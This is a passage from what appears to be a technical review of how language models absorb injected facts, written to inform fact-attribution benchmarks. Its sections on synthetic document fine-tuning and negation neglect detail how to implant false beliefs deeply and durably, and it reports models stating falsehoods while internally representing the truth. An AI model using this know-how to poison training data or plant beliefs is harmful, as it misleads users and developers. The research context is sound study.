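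All of this comes from one model and one format with short answers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a later finding that suggests a mechanism. After a model learns new facts, the words used as answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. Documents about Drosk could therefore make "Warsaw" a more likely answer for other people. A benchmark that counts only supporting documents gives an attribution method no credit for finding that influence.

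Facts that contradict what a model knows seem to damage its existing knowledge more than facts that only add to it. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) describes models trained on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 new ones. When the new facts were consistent with the old ones, the models could often learn them and keep most of what they knew. New facts that contradicted the old ones destroyed much of the existing knowledge, whatever the model's size or the training approach. A counterfactual injection is therefore likely to change many answers besides the one under test.

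### How deeply a model takes up a false fact

A model that answers "Vienna" when someone asks about Curie's birthplace may have learned only to repeat the word. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, devised a way to measure what they call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary pretraining. "Belief" is a convenient word for a pattern in the model's answers and internal states. They used three measures:

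- Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that involve it only indirectly. A model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F, should write code for a smart oven accordingly. It should also change its rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs.
- Robustness is whether the fact survives pressure. In one test, a prompt told the model that its recent training was false and that it should answer from first principles. In another, a second language model argued against the fact for four turns of conversation.
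- Internal representation is whether the model's hidden states for the fact resemble those for true statements. The researchers tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that they trained on hidden states to separate true statements from false ones.

Slocum and colleagues compared three methods of implanting facts in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. The simplest was a persuasive system prompt, the best of twenty that another language model wrote. The second, AlphaEdit, directly changes the weights that link a subject to an answer. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, in which the model trains on generated news articles, textbook passages and other texts written as if the false fact were true. They used 40,000 such documents per fact and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

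AlphaEdit did poorly on almost everything, often implanting one consequence of a fact but no coherent picture. Prompting did well on generality, but the model usually gave up the fact under pressure. Only fine-tuning on documents produced facts that passed most tests on all three measures. Letting another model reason for longer before answering made almost no difference. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact for research on direct weight editing, the approach AlphaEdit takes, so a change that passes a simple CounterFact-style question may still be shallow.

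The results depended heavily on how plausible the fact was. The 24 false facts fell into four classes:

| Class | Example | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Some training documents |
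| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Knowledge of chemistry |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Belief in the egregious facts was brittle. A model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but called the law false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The probability a model assigned to a false answer before training predicted how well the implant worked, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures.

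Standard truth probes classified most implanted facts as true, and the original facts as false, after either prompting or training on documents. Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained a stricter probe to separate the two, testing it each time on a subject it had not seen. The probe picked out most of the false facts, but not those set after the end of the training data or three of the five about earlier events, which it could not distinguish from real knowledge. This is the best available evidence that an injected fact can be stored much like a natural one, but it applies only to facts that contradict little or nothing. When the probe does pick out a fact, it may be responding to a quirk of the synthetic text, such as its many words for surprise.

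Models usually came to believe implanted facts after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. With the number of training steps fixed, repeating a smaller set of documents worked almost as well for plausible facts but worse for egregious ones. In one case, belief measured by direct questioning fell from 80% to 50% when 2,000 distinct documents replaced 40,000. A thoroughly implanted counterfactual fact is therefore highly redundant in the training data, which makes attribution harder. A fact taught with a few dozen documents is easier to trace, but the model probably learns it less deeply.

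The variety of the documents also mattered. When they were all paraphrases of a single description, models answered direct questions well but did much worse at using the fact indirectly. Fine-tuned models also mentioned their implanted fact in conversations on loosely related subjects, which models rarely do with facts they learned naturally. Mixing in web pages reduced this, as did adding a prefix to every synthetic document and excluding that prefix from the training loss.

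*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a single model to adopt whatever facts a special block in its prompt lists, which takes less compute than training a separate model for each fact. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still abandoned the facts under pushback more easily than models that had each trained on 10,000 documents about one fact.

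### When the true fact survives

Training a model to give a false answer can also leave the true one intact. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 recent events for which the model strongly preferred the true outcome. For each event, they generated one set of training answers by instructing a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. They generated the other set with a prompt that described a coherent world in which the false outcome had happened. They removed these prompts from the training data, so only the answers differed.

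Every model trained on instructed answers asserted the false outcome, but for many of the events, a truth probe still scored the true outcome higher. In models trained on the coherent story, the probe usually scored the false outcome higher. Judged only by the models' answers, both kinds of training would have seemed to replace the fact.

The more strongly a model trained on instructed answers still represented the true fact internally, the more often it gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. The correlation across events was 0.96 on one set of questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this happens because what the model states does not match what it represents. However, the correlation comes from only 12 events and one main model, and the two sets of answers also differed in wording.

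If the true answer survives, the counterfactual injection tests overriding rather than learning, because the model's pretraining documents still support the true answer. A query about Curie in a format other than the one used in the injection may produce "Warsaw", and an attribution method would then have to find the original articles instead of the injected ones.

### Negation neglect

Slocum and colleagues also tested documents that opened with a notice saying that they were synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version of the notice listed the false parts. The notices weakened the model's belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones, even though the model judged the documents false when asked. Training in a chat format with an instruction to pretend that the fact was true did prevent the model from believing it. Slocum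 and colleagues suspect that this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

In 2026, researchers tested much heavier warnings and named the effect negation neglect. They invented six claims, for example that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and generated documents that described each claim as true. They then added several sentences before and after each document saying it was fabricated. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-397B separately on each claim. It affirmed the claims in 2.5% of its answers before training and 88.6% after. When trained without the warnings, it affirmed them in 92.4%. When the researchers instead put the same documents in the model's prompt, it affirmed the claims 15.3% of the time.

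Adding the true version of events, such as the name of the real winner, lowered the figure to 39.9%. Writing the denial into the claim itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", nearly removed the effect, with 0% for one claim and 7% for another. The second claim was that an invented man called Brennan Holloway was not a dentist. After training, the model denied that he was one in open questions but still filled in "dentist" when completing a sentence about him, so even a correct denial had linked his name to the profession. When the researchers excluded words about dentistry from the training loss, the figure fell to 1.6%.

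The researchers' explanation is that gradient descent favours solutions in which the claim is true. They trained a model on documents that carried warnings, together with chat answers that denied the claim, and it learned to fit both. When they dropped the chat answers and continued training on the documents, its belief in the claim quickly returned. They do not know where this bias comes from. They fine-tuned on large sets of documents about one claim, so it is uncertain whether the same thing happens when a few such documents are scattered through pretraining.

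Negation neglect complicates benchmarks because a model that states that Sheeran won the race may have learned this from a document that calls the story a fabrication. An answer key limited to documents that support the claim would omit that document, and a language model carefully checking for support would reject it. BM25 would rank it highly because it matches words regardless of what a sentence asserts. In this case, a simple text search could come closer to finding the causes than a method that takes meaning into account.

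### What a false fact does to other beliefs

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* examines neighbouring statements as well as the implanted fact. The author fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, each on three sets of 40,000 to 80,000 synthetic documents. One set gave wrong instructions for baking cakes, one announced the discovery of a dwarf planet, and one claimed that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where they are calculated. A probe trained on statements about Spanish translations then estimated how true each model represented a statement to be, from 0 to 1.

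| Implanted claim | 3B model, before | 3B model, after | 8B model, before | 8B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Dwarf planet | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Mathematics by location | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.94 |

For each claim, the author also wrote 20 statements that the claim makes more likely, the negations of those 20 statements, and 20 unrelated statements. In the smaller model, the average score of the likely consequences rose for all three claims, but the scores of unrelated statements also changed. In the larger model, the scores of unrelated statements stayed stable, but the average score of the likely consequences rose only for the claim about mathematics. For example, the larger model learned that a planet had been discovered but did not become more confident that school curricula would change.

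The author also reports that neighbouring statements with very low or very high starting scores changed the most, and concludes that extreme confidence does not protect against change. Part of this could be mechanical, since a score near 0 has more room to rise, but unrelated statements showed no such trend, which counts against a purely mechanical explanation. The finding doesn't conflict with Slocum and colleagues' result on plausibility, because the cake claim, which started lowest in both models, rose a long way but still finished lowest.

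More broadly, the models became worse at separating plain truths, such as the location of the Great Wall, from plain falsehoods. In the larger model, the difference between the average scores of the two groups fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on a false claim. Training on two sets of ordinary dialogue left it unchanged. But training on mathematics problems lowered it to 0.75, about as much as the false claims did, so the cause may be an unusual kind of text rather than falsehood. The experiments lack a control set of synthetic documents that are written in the same way but state true facts. The models are also small, the lists of statements are short, and the probe may have drifted, although refitting it gave similar directions.

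### Which injection stands in for which natural fact

Researchers usually choose fictional facts because nothing else in training bears on them, so the source is certain. Gekhman and colleagues considered invented facts and decided against them. They argued that facts with both an invented subject and an invented answer represent only a small part of what a model has to learn, because the model usually already knows the subject of a new fact. They also argued that training on a real subject with a false answer updates an existing fact instead of adding a new one. They therefore used real facts that the model didn't know. Finding these took more than 15 million model answers, and they put the error rate at 3% at most.

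Inventing a fact ensures that only the injected documents state it, but the model's answer also depends on what it learned from other training data. No earlier document says where Drosk was born, but many teach the model what a birthplace is, that Warsaw is a city, and that a name like Drosk may be Slavic. Using numbered entities, as FTRACE-SYNTH does, or training a model only on invented biographies avoids most of these connections. But a method could then do very well on the benchmark without having to distinguish a source from a partial clue, which it must do with natural facts.

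The reply that natural facts always enter a web of related knowledge is strongest for famous subjects. A minor official who appears on two web pages has hardly more connections than Drosk does. So the best choice of injected fact depends on the natural fact that researchers want to imitate:

| Natural fact | Best stand-in | What the stand-in lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about an obscure person, in a few documents | A fictional person with an ordinary-looking name and few documents, some of which omit the fact | Accidental mentions and other people with the same name |
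| A recent event, or an unknown detail about a well-known subject | A real fact that the model doesn't know, or a plausible invented event after its training data ends | Certainty that no earlier document hints at the answer |
| A fact that has changed, or a widespread falsehood | A counterfactual fact in varied documents that tell a coherent story | True documents that keep appearing alongside the false ones |
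| A long-established fact about a famous subject | A fictional fact with many varied documents, which imitates only the redundancy | The related facts from which a model could infer the answer |

Counterfactual facts represent ordinary learning poorly, since few natural facts have to displace a confident wrong answer. They are closer to cases where a developer wants to know where a chatbot picked up a falsehood that better sources contradict. Tests for that purpose should check that the false answer has replaced the true one, by rewording the questions and putting some pressure on the model, before trying to trace the answer's source.

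## Models trained only on invented biographies

Some researchers train a small model from scratch only on biographies of invented people, to keep a pretrained model's background knowledge out of the test. They then know everything in the training data, including how often each fact appears, how it is worded and which other facts appear with it.

### Making the corpus

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, built the corpus that most later studies copy. They wanted to know whether a model that correctly answers where Abraham Lincoln was born learned this from a biography or from a similar question in its training data. With web data, nobody can rule out a similar question, because it may be paraphrased or written in French.

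The dataset describes 100,000 invented people, each with a unique full name and six attributes. A program picked the attribute values independently and at random from fixed lists, except that the work city is always the location of the employer's headquarters.

| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 |
| Birth city | 200 |
| University | 300 |
| Major | 100 |
| Employer | 263 |
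| Work city | Follows from the employer |

The program then wrote a six-sentence biography for each person, with one sentence per attribute, each based on one of about 50 templates. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and goes on to her childhood in Princeton, her degree in communications and her job at Meta. The biographies average 73 tokens, so the basic corpus has about 7.3 million tokens, compared with 160 billion in C4. For a second, more natural corpus, a language model with 30 billion parameters wrote a short free-form biography from each person's attributes.

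Each person also has six questions, one per attribute. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a model on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on the questions and answers for half of the people, and tested it on the other half. The people in the test appeared in the training data only in their biographies, so apart from lucky guesses, the model could answer correctly only by extracting the facts from those biographies.

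### Memorizing a biography without learning its facts

In the basic setting, the model was trained on one biography per person, repeated 540 times. It predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy, so it had memorized the biographies. After fine-tuning on questions about some of the people, it could answer those questions, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other people correctly. It did best on birth dates (33%), which always came first after the name. A model with 682 million parameters, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed.

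Limited storage capacity can't explain this. The program chose each attribute at random from a list of known length, so one person's attributes contain about 47 bits of information and those of all 100,000 people about 4.7 million bits. A later part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), estimates that language models can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. By that estimate, the smallest model in these tests, with 124 million parameters, could store about 50 times the information in all the attributes.

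What helped was variety in the biographies:

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers about held-out people |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five, differing in wording only | 41% |
| Five, differing in sentence order only | 70% |
| Five, differing in wording and order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li probed the model's hidden state at several points in a biography for the attributes still to come. With one biography per person, the probe could name the employer only about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until just before the employer's name, when it was always right. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from everything before it in the text, including the birth date and the university, whereas a question supplies only the person's name. With five biographies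 that varied in wording and order, the probe was almost always right about every attribute as soon as the model had read the person's name.

The timing of the questions also mattered. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions and answers about half of the people in pretraining from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, with only one biography per person. They compare this to studying past exam papers, because the model first learned the facts from the questions and only later connected them to the biographies.

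### Well-documented people help the rest

In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and left the original people with one each. They fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the training text about them was unchanged. With the free-form biographies, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. When they replaced the celebrity biographies with WikiBook, a corpus of ordinary English, the model's English improved but it still couldn't answer questions about the people.

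A fact-tracing benchmark would count the celebrity biographies as wrong results for a question about one of the other people, because they don't state or imply anything about that person. Yet removing them all would lower accuracy on such questions by more than 80 points, so as a group they have a large causal influence. The influence of any single one is presumably tiny, since there are 500,000 of them.

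The experiment may also explain why a pretrained model needs less variety. CATT's models had already been trained on a great deal of text that repeats facts about the same subject in different forms, and they reached 89% after one document per function. The two tests are not closely matched, but the difference in results is a reason not to apply the 9.7% to facts injected into pretrained models.

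### How to measure knowledge alone

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, rewrote the corpus's templates so that the person's name and the type of attribute always come before the value, as in "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai". Predicting "Shanghai" then requires knowledge of the person, and the loss on the attribute values measures how much of it the model has. This let them follow learning step by step without fine-tuning a copy of the model at every checkpoint, which asking questions would have required.

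Two further steps separate this knowledge from other abilities. For each person, Zucchet and colleagues kept 5 of the 25 templates per attribute out of training and tested the model only on those. A model that had merely memorized sentences would do badly. They also worked out the lowest loss that a model could reach if it knew the lists of values but nothing about any particular person. If attribute a has |Vₐ| equally likely values, the average of this loss over the six attributes is

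$$L_{\text{no knowledge}} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{a}\ln |V_a|.$$

A model that guesses a person's major uniformly from a list of 100 has an expected loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. The average across all the attributes, whose lists include 800 cities and 500 companies, is about 6.8. A model with a lower average loss must have learned something about individual people.

The link between employer and city was also removed from this corpus, so no fact in it follows from another. The main model has 44 million parameters. In the default setting, it trains on about two million biographies of 64,000 people, or 32 per person, with new wording and order chosen each time.

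### The plateau before the facts

The model learned in three phases. It first learned which values are possible, which quickly brought its loss down to the no-knowledge level. The loss then plateaued for a long time. Finally, the model began to learn which values belong to which person. Zucchet and colleagues found the same pattern with other learning rates, with models of up to 400 million parameters and with a recurrent network. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, which they varied from 4,000 to 256,000.

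Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to a model's next prediction. To recall an attribute, the model has to attend to the person's name. Until it learns to, training spreads the correction for a wrong prediction over irrelevant words and barely changes the part of the network that processes the name. To test this, they trained a new model from scratch with the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau. The new model had no plateau. Patterns from earlier in the first model's training helped less.

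Unequal exposure shortened the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues made the probability of choosing the i-th person proportional to i^−α, so that everyone is equally likely to be chosen when α = 0. The plateau was shortest for α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the number of people. At α = 0.7 and with 64,000 people, the model reads about the first person roughly 2,300 times as often as about the last. Reading about some people often helps the model develop the right attention patterns sooner, which partly explains the celebrity effect. But the model learns the rarest people slowly under such a distribution, so equal exposure is better once the plateau is over. A schedule that began with a subset of people and then included everyone did better than any fixed distribution, reaching 94.9% accuracy with 128,000 people.

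The plateau is a particular problem for ideal TracIn. The loss on the attributes barely falls during this phase, so its biographies get almost no credit in total, although they taught the model to attend to names. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't retain the facts it is trained on before the plateau ends. If so, a biography may teach the model how to learn facts without teaching it the facts in that biography.

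### Errors and damage from new facts

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. An ideal model's loss on these people would equal the no-knowledge loss. Once the model began to learn facts about the people in its training data, its loss on the unseen people rose above that level because it gave confident wrong answers. It was still less confident about unseen people than about those in the training data, so low confidence is some evidence that an answer is invented.

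When the model was fine-tuned on biographies of new people, its accuracy on the old people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse with more new people. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data reduced the eventual loss of knowledge but didn't prevent the initial drop. Gekhman and colleagues had seen a milder form of this effect with real facts in a much larger model.

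The damage came from training on unfamiliar people, not from further training itself. In one test, the model had learned only about 50% of the facts about 120,000 rarely mentioned people, and fine-tuning on those same people raised the figure to nearly 70% without a collapse. Attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning on new people, so Zucchet and colleagues suspect that new facts overwrite old ones in the feed-forward layers, which store associations. A toy network with no attention, trained on 8,192 random pairs, showed the same drop in performance.

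The size of this effect probably depends on the artificial corpus. Zucchet and colleagues report more forgetting than an earlier study that inserted invented passages into the training of an ordinary language model. They attribute the difference to the more abrupt change of training data in their own experiments.

### The reversal curse, with invented and real people

Few results from invented people have been checked directly on real ones. The best known is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to answer A when asked about B. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on invented celebrities. These models had already been trained on web text, but Berglund and colleagues note that Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch on synthetic data.

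One set of 30 facts always gave the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another 30 facts always gave the description first. Each of these facts had 30 paraphrases in the same order. A third set gave each fact in both orders, so that the model could learn that the order is reversible.

For the check on real people, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4, then a leading model, to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. For the 1,573 child-parent pairs it got right, they then gave it the parent's name and asked for the child.

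| Facts | Order as learned, or celebrity to parent | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, name first in training | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented, description first in training | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Real celebrities and their parents | 79% | 33% |

When questions reversed the invented facts, the models assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name. None of 12 statistical tests across four model sizes found a difference.

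The check on real people is weaker evidence. Berglund and colleagues didn't know what GPT-4 had read and call their conclusion tentative. They also say OpenAI may have trained the model to withhold information about private individuals. But Llama-1 base models, which have had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child. The 33% figure is generous in that an answer counted as correct if any of ten attempts succeeded.

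The results with invented facts correctly predicted that models would recall real facts better in one direction than the other, but they wouldn't have predicted that GPT-4 could reverse a third of the celebrity-parent pairs. It could probably do so because the web contains some sentences that name the parent first, whereas the researchers kept all such sentences out of the invented sets. The experiment with invented facts isolates the effect of training on one word order, while the one with real celebrities measures the effect of training on an unknown mixture of both orders.

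The reversal curse depends partly on how a model learns. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that on one reversed task, GLM reached about 80% accuracy, while Llama, which has a different training objective, scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the curse persists in ordinary models even after trillions of tokens because many facts are rare. They propose training on each text in both directions while keeping names intact.

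The reversal curse also affects which documents an attribution method should find. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" supports the answer to "Which famous physicist was born in Warsaw?", but training on it may not help a model answer that question. Berglund and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to pretrained models and found that training examples in the same order as the query were far more influential than examples in the reverse order. BM25 ignores word order and would rank both kinds alike. A benchmark that counts every document stating the fact as correct would penalize a method for leaving out reverse-order documents even if they had no effect on the model's answer.

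### What full control buys and what it removes

Training only on biographies lets researchers change one property of the data and retrain with everything else the same. This has so far given the clearest evidence that five varied biographies teach a fact better than one, and that documents about other people can determine whether a model can use that fact. The models also need little compute to train. Zucchet and colleagues list 78 hours of training for 25 runs of their main experiment, or about three hours each.

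Natural facts are much harder to study at this scale. *Under the Influence* trained similar models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. Only 601 of its 7,731 test facts had names that occurred together more than ten times, and the resulting model answered 3.6% of the questions correctly.

The cost of control is that the corpus lacks several things that natural facts have:

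- Web text. Every document in the corpus states the facts the researchers ask about. In natural data, most documents have nothing to do with a given fact, and many that mention both names don't state it.
- Related facts. A person's birthplace says nothing about her language or university, so the corpus contains no partial clues to an answer.
- Variety of form. Even 50 templates per attribute leave every biography in the same six-part shape, and Zucchet and colleagues repeat the full name in every sentence.
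- Scale. Most of these models have under a billion parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results in later work with a billion parameters and 20 million people, which is still small.

Researchers can add some features of natural data to invented biographies. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) builds its biographies from a graph with 39 relations, including eight pairs of inverses such as parent and child, so that one person's facts imply facts about another. Other studies check whether a result also appears in natural data. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studies 1,000 invented people whose biographies contradict each other and 1,000 whose biographies don't, then repeats its tests on a dataset of real facts that change over time or are in dispute. *The Future of Facts* (2026) teaches open models 150 invented facts, then looks for the same learning pattern in closed Gemini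 and GPT models by comparing topics and years that have more web coverage with those that have less. This comparison can show that a pattern carries over, but web coverage is only a rough measure of what a model read.

The plateau is probably the result that carries over least directly to models trained on web text. Attending to names helps predict many kinds of web text, so these models may develop the necessary circuits long before they encounter a particular person. Zucchet and colleagues only speculate that natural text produces similar plateaus. There is better evidence that the advantage of varied wording carries over, because Slocum and colleagues found a similar effect in a large pretrained model.

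### Attribution on biography corpora

These corpora seem well suited to testing attribution methods. A search found no study that had run such methods on a model trained only on invented biographies, though one may exist. *Under the Influence* checks influence functions by retraining, but it uses natural facts, and none of the earlier fact-attribution studies it reviews used a biography-only model. The closest case found is FakeWiki, but Li and colleagues added its articles to models already trained on web text.

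An attribution test on such a corpus would need an answer key that includes more than each person's own biographies. For Anya Forger's employer, the key would include her biographies, the biographies of well-documented people and the question-answer pairs that taught the model to respond. Researchers could measure each group's influence by retraining without it. Each run would take about three hours with a model the size of Zucchet and colleagues'. They could then check whether a method scores the three groups in proportion to their measured influence, which is impossible with a benchmark based only on supporting documents.

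Zucchet and colleagues raise another use for attribution methods that needs no list of supporting documents. Their model can give a confident wrong answer about a person it has never read about. No document states that answer about that person, and Zucchet and colleagues leave open which people in the training data it came from. One could test a method's suggestions by removing the biographies it picks and checking whether the wrong answer changes.

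## Invented facts inserted into real pretraining runs

Some researchers take a normal pretraining run, keep nearly all of its text and add a small number of invented documents. They know when and how often each invented fact appeared in training, while the rest of the data stays natural. This lets them study what happens to a fact among billions of words about other things, which a model trained only on biographies can't show.

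*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* reports experiments of this kind on OLMo. OLMo's developers published its checkpoints, optimizer state and the order of its training data. The researchers could therefore resume training from a checkpoint and have it proceed almost as it had the first time, apart from the invented passages they added.

### How the passages entered OLMo's training

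The researchers used GPT-4 to write 120 passages about invented entities, with descriptions from Wikipedia as templates. One passage is about the fortieth government of Mars, led by a prime minister called Zorgon and his deputy Calidus. The researchers resumed training of the OLMo model with 7 billion parameters from points at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and did the same with a 1-billion-parameter model. Each training step uses 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. The researchers put each injected passage at the start of a sequence and cut the same number of tokens from the end.

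They divided the passages among three schedules:

- Once: the model read each of 40 passages a single time, at the start.
- Duplicates: the model read each of another 40 passages ten times in identical form, once every 100 steps.
- Paraphrases: the model read each of the last 40 passages ten times, once every 100 steps, in a different wording each time.

After these 1,000 steps, training continued for another 1,500 steps on ordinary text. The researchers tested each passage with 15 sentences whose last words were missing, and recorded the log probability that the model gave the missing words after every step. These test sentences, called probes, have three depths:

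| Depth of probe | Where the sentence comes from | End of the sentence | Missing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Copied from the passage | "underwent significant political reform under" | Zorgon's leadership |
| Semantic generalization | Paraphrase of a copied sentence | "experienced substantial political transformation during" | Zorgon's leadership |
| Compositional generalization | New sentence that combines several parts of the passage | "rapidly expedited the transitory phase of the" | Martian democratic system |

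Some of these probes are weak tests of whether the model learned a fact. A model that has learned to associate Zorgon with Martian politics will assign a higher probability to "Zorgon's leadership" even if it has not learned that he carried out a reform. The researchers also measured only probabilities, not what the model would write when asked.

### Each exposure raises the probability, which then falls

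The gain that effectivity measures is spread over multiple steps because the optimizer has momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each update. In OLMo's training, a gradient's weight is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, leaving about 0.5% after 50 steps. The researchers therefore looked for the highest log probability within 50 steps of each exposure.

Let ℓ(q, t) be the log probability of the missing words of probe q at step t. Let tᵢ be the step of the i-th exposure, tᵢ* the step of the peak that follows it, and N the number of exposures. Effectivity E and retainability R are then

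$$E(q,i)=\ell(q,t_i^{*})-\ell(q,t_i),\qquad R(q,t)=\frac{\ell(q,t_N^{*}+t)-\ell(q,t_1)}{\ell(q,t_N^{*})-\ell(q,t_1)}.$$

Suppose the missing words have a probability of 0.001 before the first exposure, 0.02 at the peak after the tenth, and 0.006 a hundred steps later. The log probabilities are −6.9, −3.9 and −5.1. The ten exposures raised the log probability by 3.0, and 1.8 of that gain remains, so the retainability after 100 steps is 0.6. A retainability of zero means that the words are no more likely than they were before the first exposure.

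On every schedule, the average log probability jumped right after the model trained on a passage, then fell until the next exposure. With ten exposures, the gains accumulated faster than the declines. Log probability rose most on memorization probes and least on compositional probes. Duplicates produced larger jumps than paraphrases at all three depths, but the model also forgot them faster, and by step 2,000 the two groups had similar log probabilities. After training on paraphrases, the model did almost as well on reworded sentences as on copied ones.

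The first exposure to a passage had the largest effect, and each later exposure had a smaller, roughly equal effect. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the smaller one. A model already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from a passage than one trained on 170 billion. The researchers suggest that training on more data mainly helps by exposing the model to more facts more often, rather than by making it better at learning them.

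However, the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, could have hidden an improvement. Developers usually lower it as pretraining goes on, and OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model started from a rate of 0.00028 at the earliest of the three checkpoints and 0.0001 at the latest. The late model may have been better at learning but taken smaller steps. To check, the researchers trained all three checkpoints at the same constant learning rate, the average of the three original rates, and effectivity still did not rise.

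That is fairly good evidence, but to save computation the control used 128 sequences per step instead of 2,048, so each invented passage made up a 16 times larger share of the batch. The control therefore shows that the result holds in a second setting, where learning from one passage was easier, but it doesn't show exactly what would have happened in the original run.

### When an injected fact is lost

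After the last exposure, retainability fell along a nearly straight line when the researchers plotted it against the logarithm of the number of steps. The line explained more than 80% of the variation for memorization and semantic probes, and more than 65% for compositional ones. Its slope is the decay constant a, the fraction of the gain that the model loses each time the number of steps grows by a fixed factor:

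$$R(t_1)-R(t_2)\approx a\,\log\frac{t_2}{t_1}.$$

| Schedule | Probe | 170 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens | 1.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Memorization | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Duplicates | Semantic | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Duplicates | Compositional | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | Memorization | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrases | Semantic | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
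| Paraphrases | Compositional | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The study doesn't state the base of the logarithm, which determines what 0.25 means. The researchers also extended each line to zero retainability and listed the logarithm of the number of tokens there. For duplicates and memorization at the middle checkpoint, this value is 11.02. With natural logarithms, that would be about 61,000 tokens, a small part of one training step. With base 10, it is about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps, which is plausible.

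The decay constant must also use base 10, so a value of 0.25 means that the model loses a quarter of the original gain with every tenfold increase in the number of steps. If the constant used the natural logarithm, a line that reaches zero at 25,000 steps would put retainability at 1.38 after 100 steps, meaning the model had kept 138% of what it gained. In base 10, a line with the same slope and endpoint gives 0.60.

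The next table applies this to memorization probes at the middle checkpoint. The line for paraphrases has a slope of 0.21 and reaches zero at about 56,000 steps.

| Steps after the last peak | Tokens read | Gain retained, duplicates | Gain retained, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 billion | 60% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 4 billion | 35% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 42 billion | 10% | 16% |
| 25,000 | 105 billion | 0% | 7% |

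In the earlier example, a duplicated passage raised the probability from 0.001 to 0.02. The formula gives a probability of 0.006 after 100 steps and 0.003 after 1,000. After 25,000 steps the probability is back to 0.001, which means the model has forgotten the fact.

The researchers observed only the first 1,500 of those steps, so the last two rows extrapolate far past the data. Within the observed period, duplicates and paraphrases kept almost the same share of their gains. For semantic probes at this checkpoint, the extrapolated line reaches zero slightly sooner for paraphrases than for duplicates. Paraphrases therefore have only a modest advantage in retention, although it appears in seven of the nine pairs of decay constants.

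The researchers call the decay a power law, but a true power law approaches zero without reaching it, while a declining straight line against log t eventually crosses zero. Whether an injected fact disappears completely or leaves a small trace therefore depends on which curve still fits after 1,500 steps, and nobody has shown that the straight line does.

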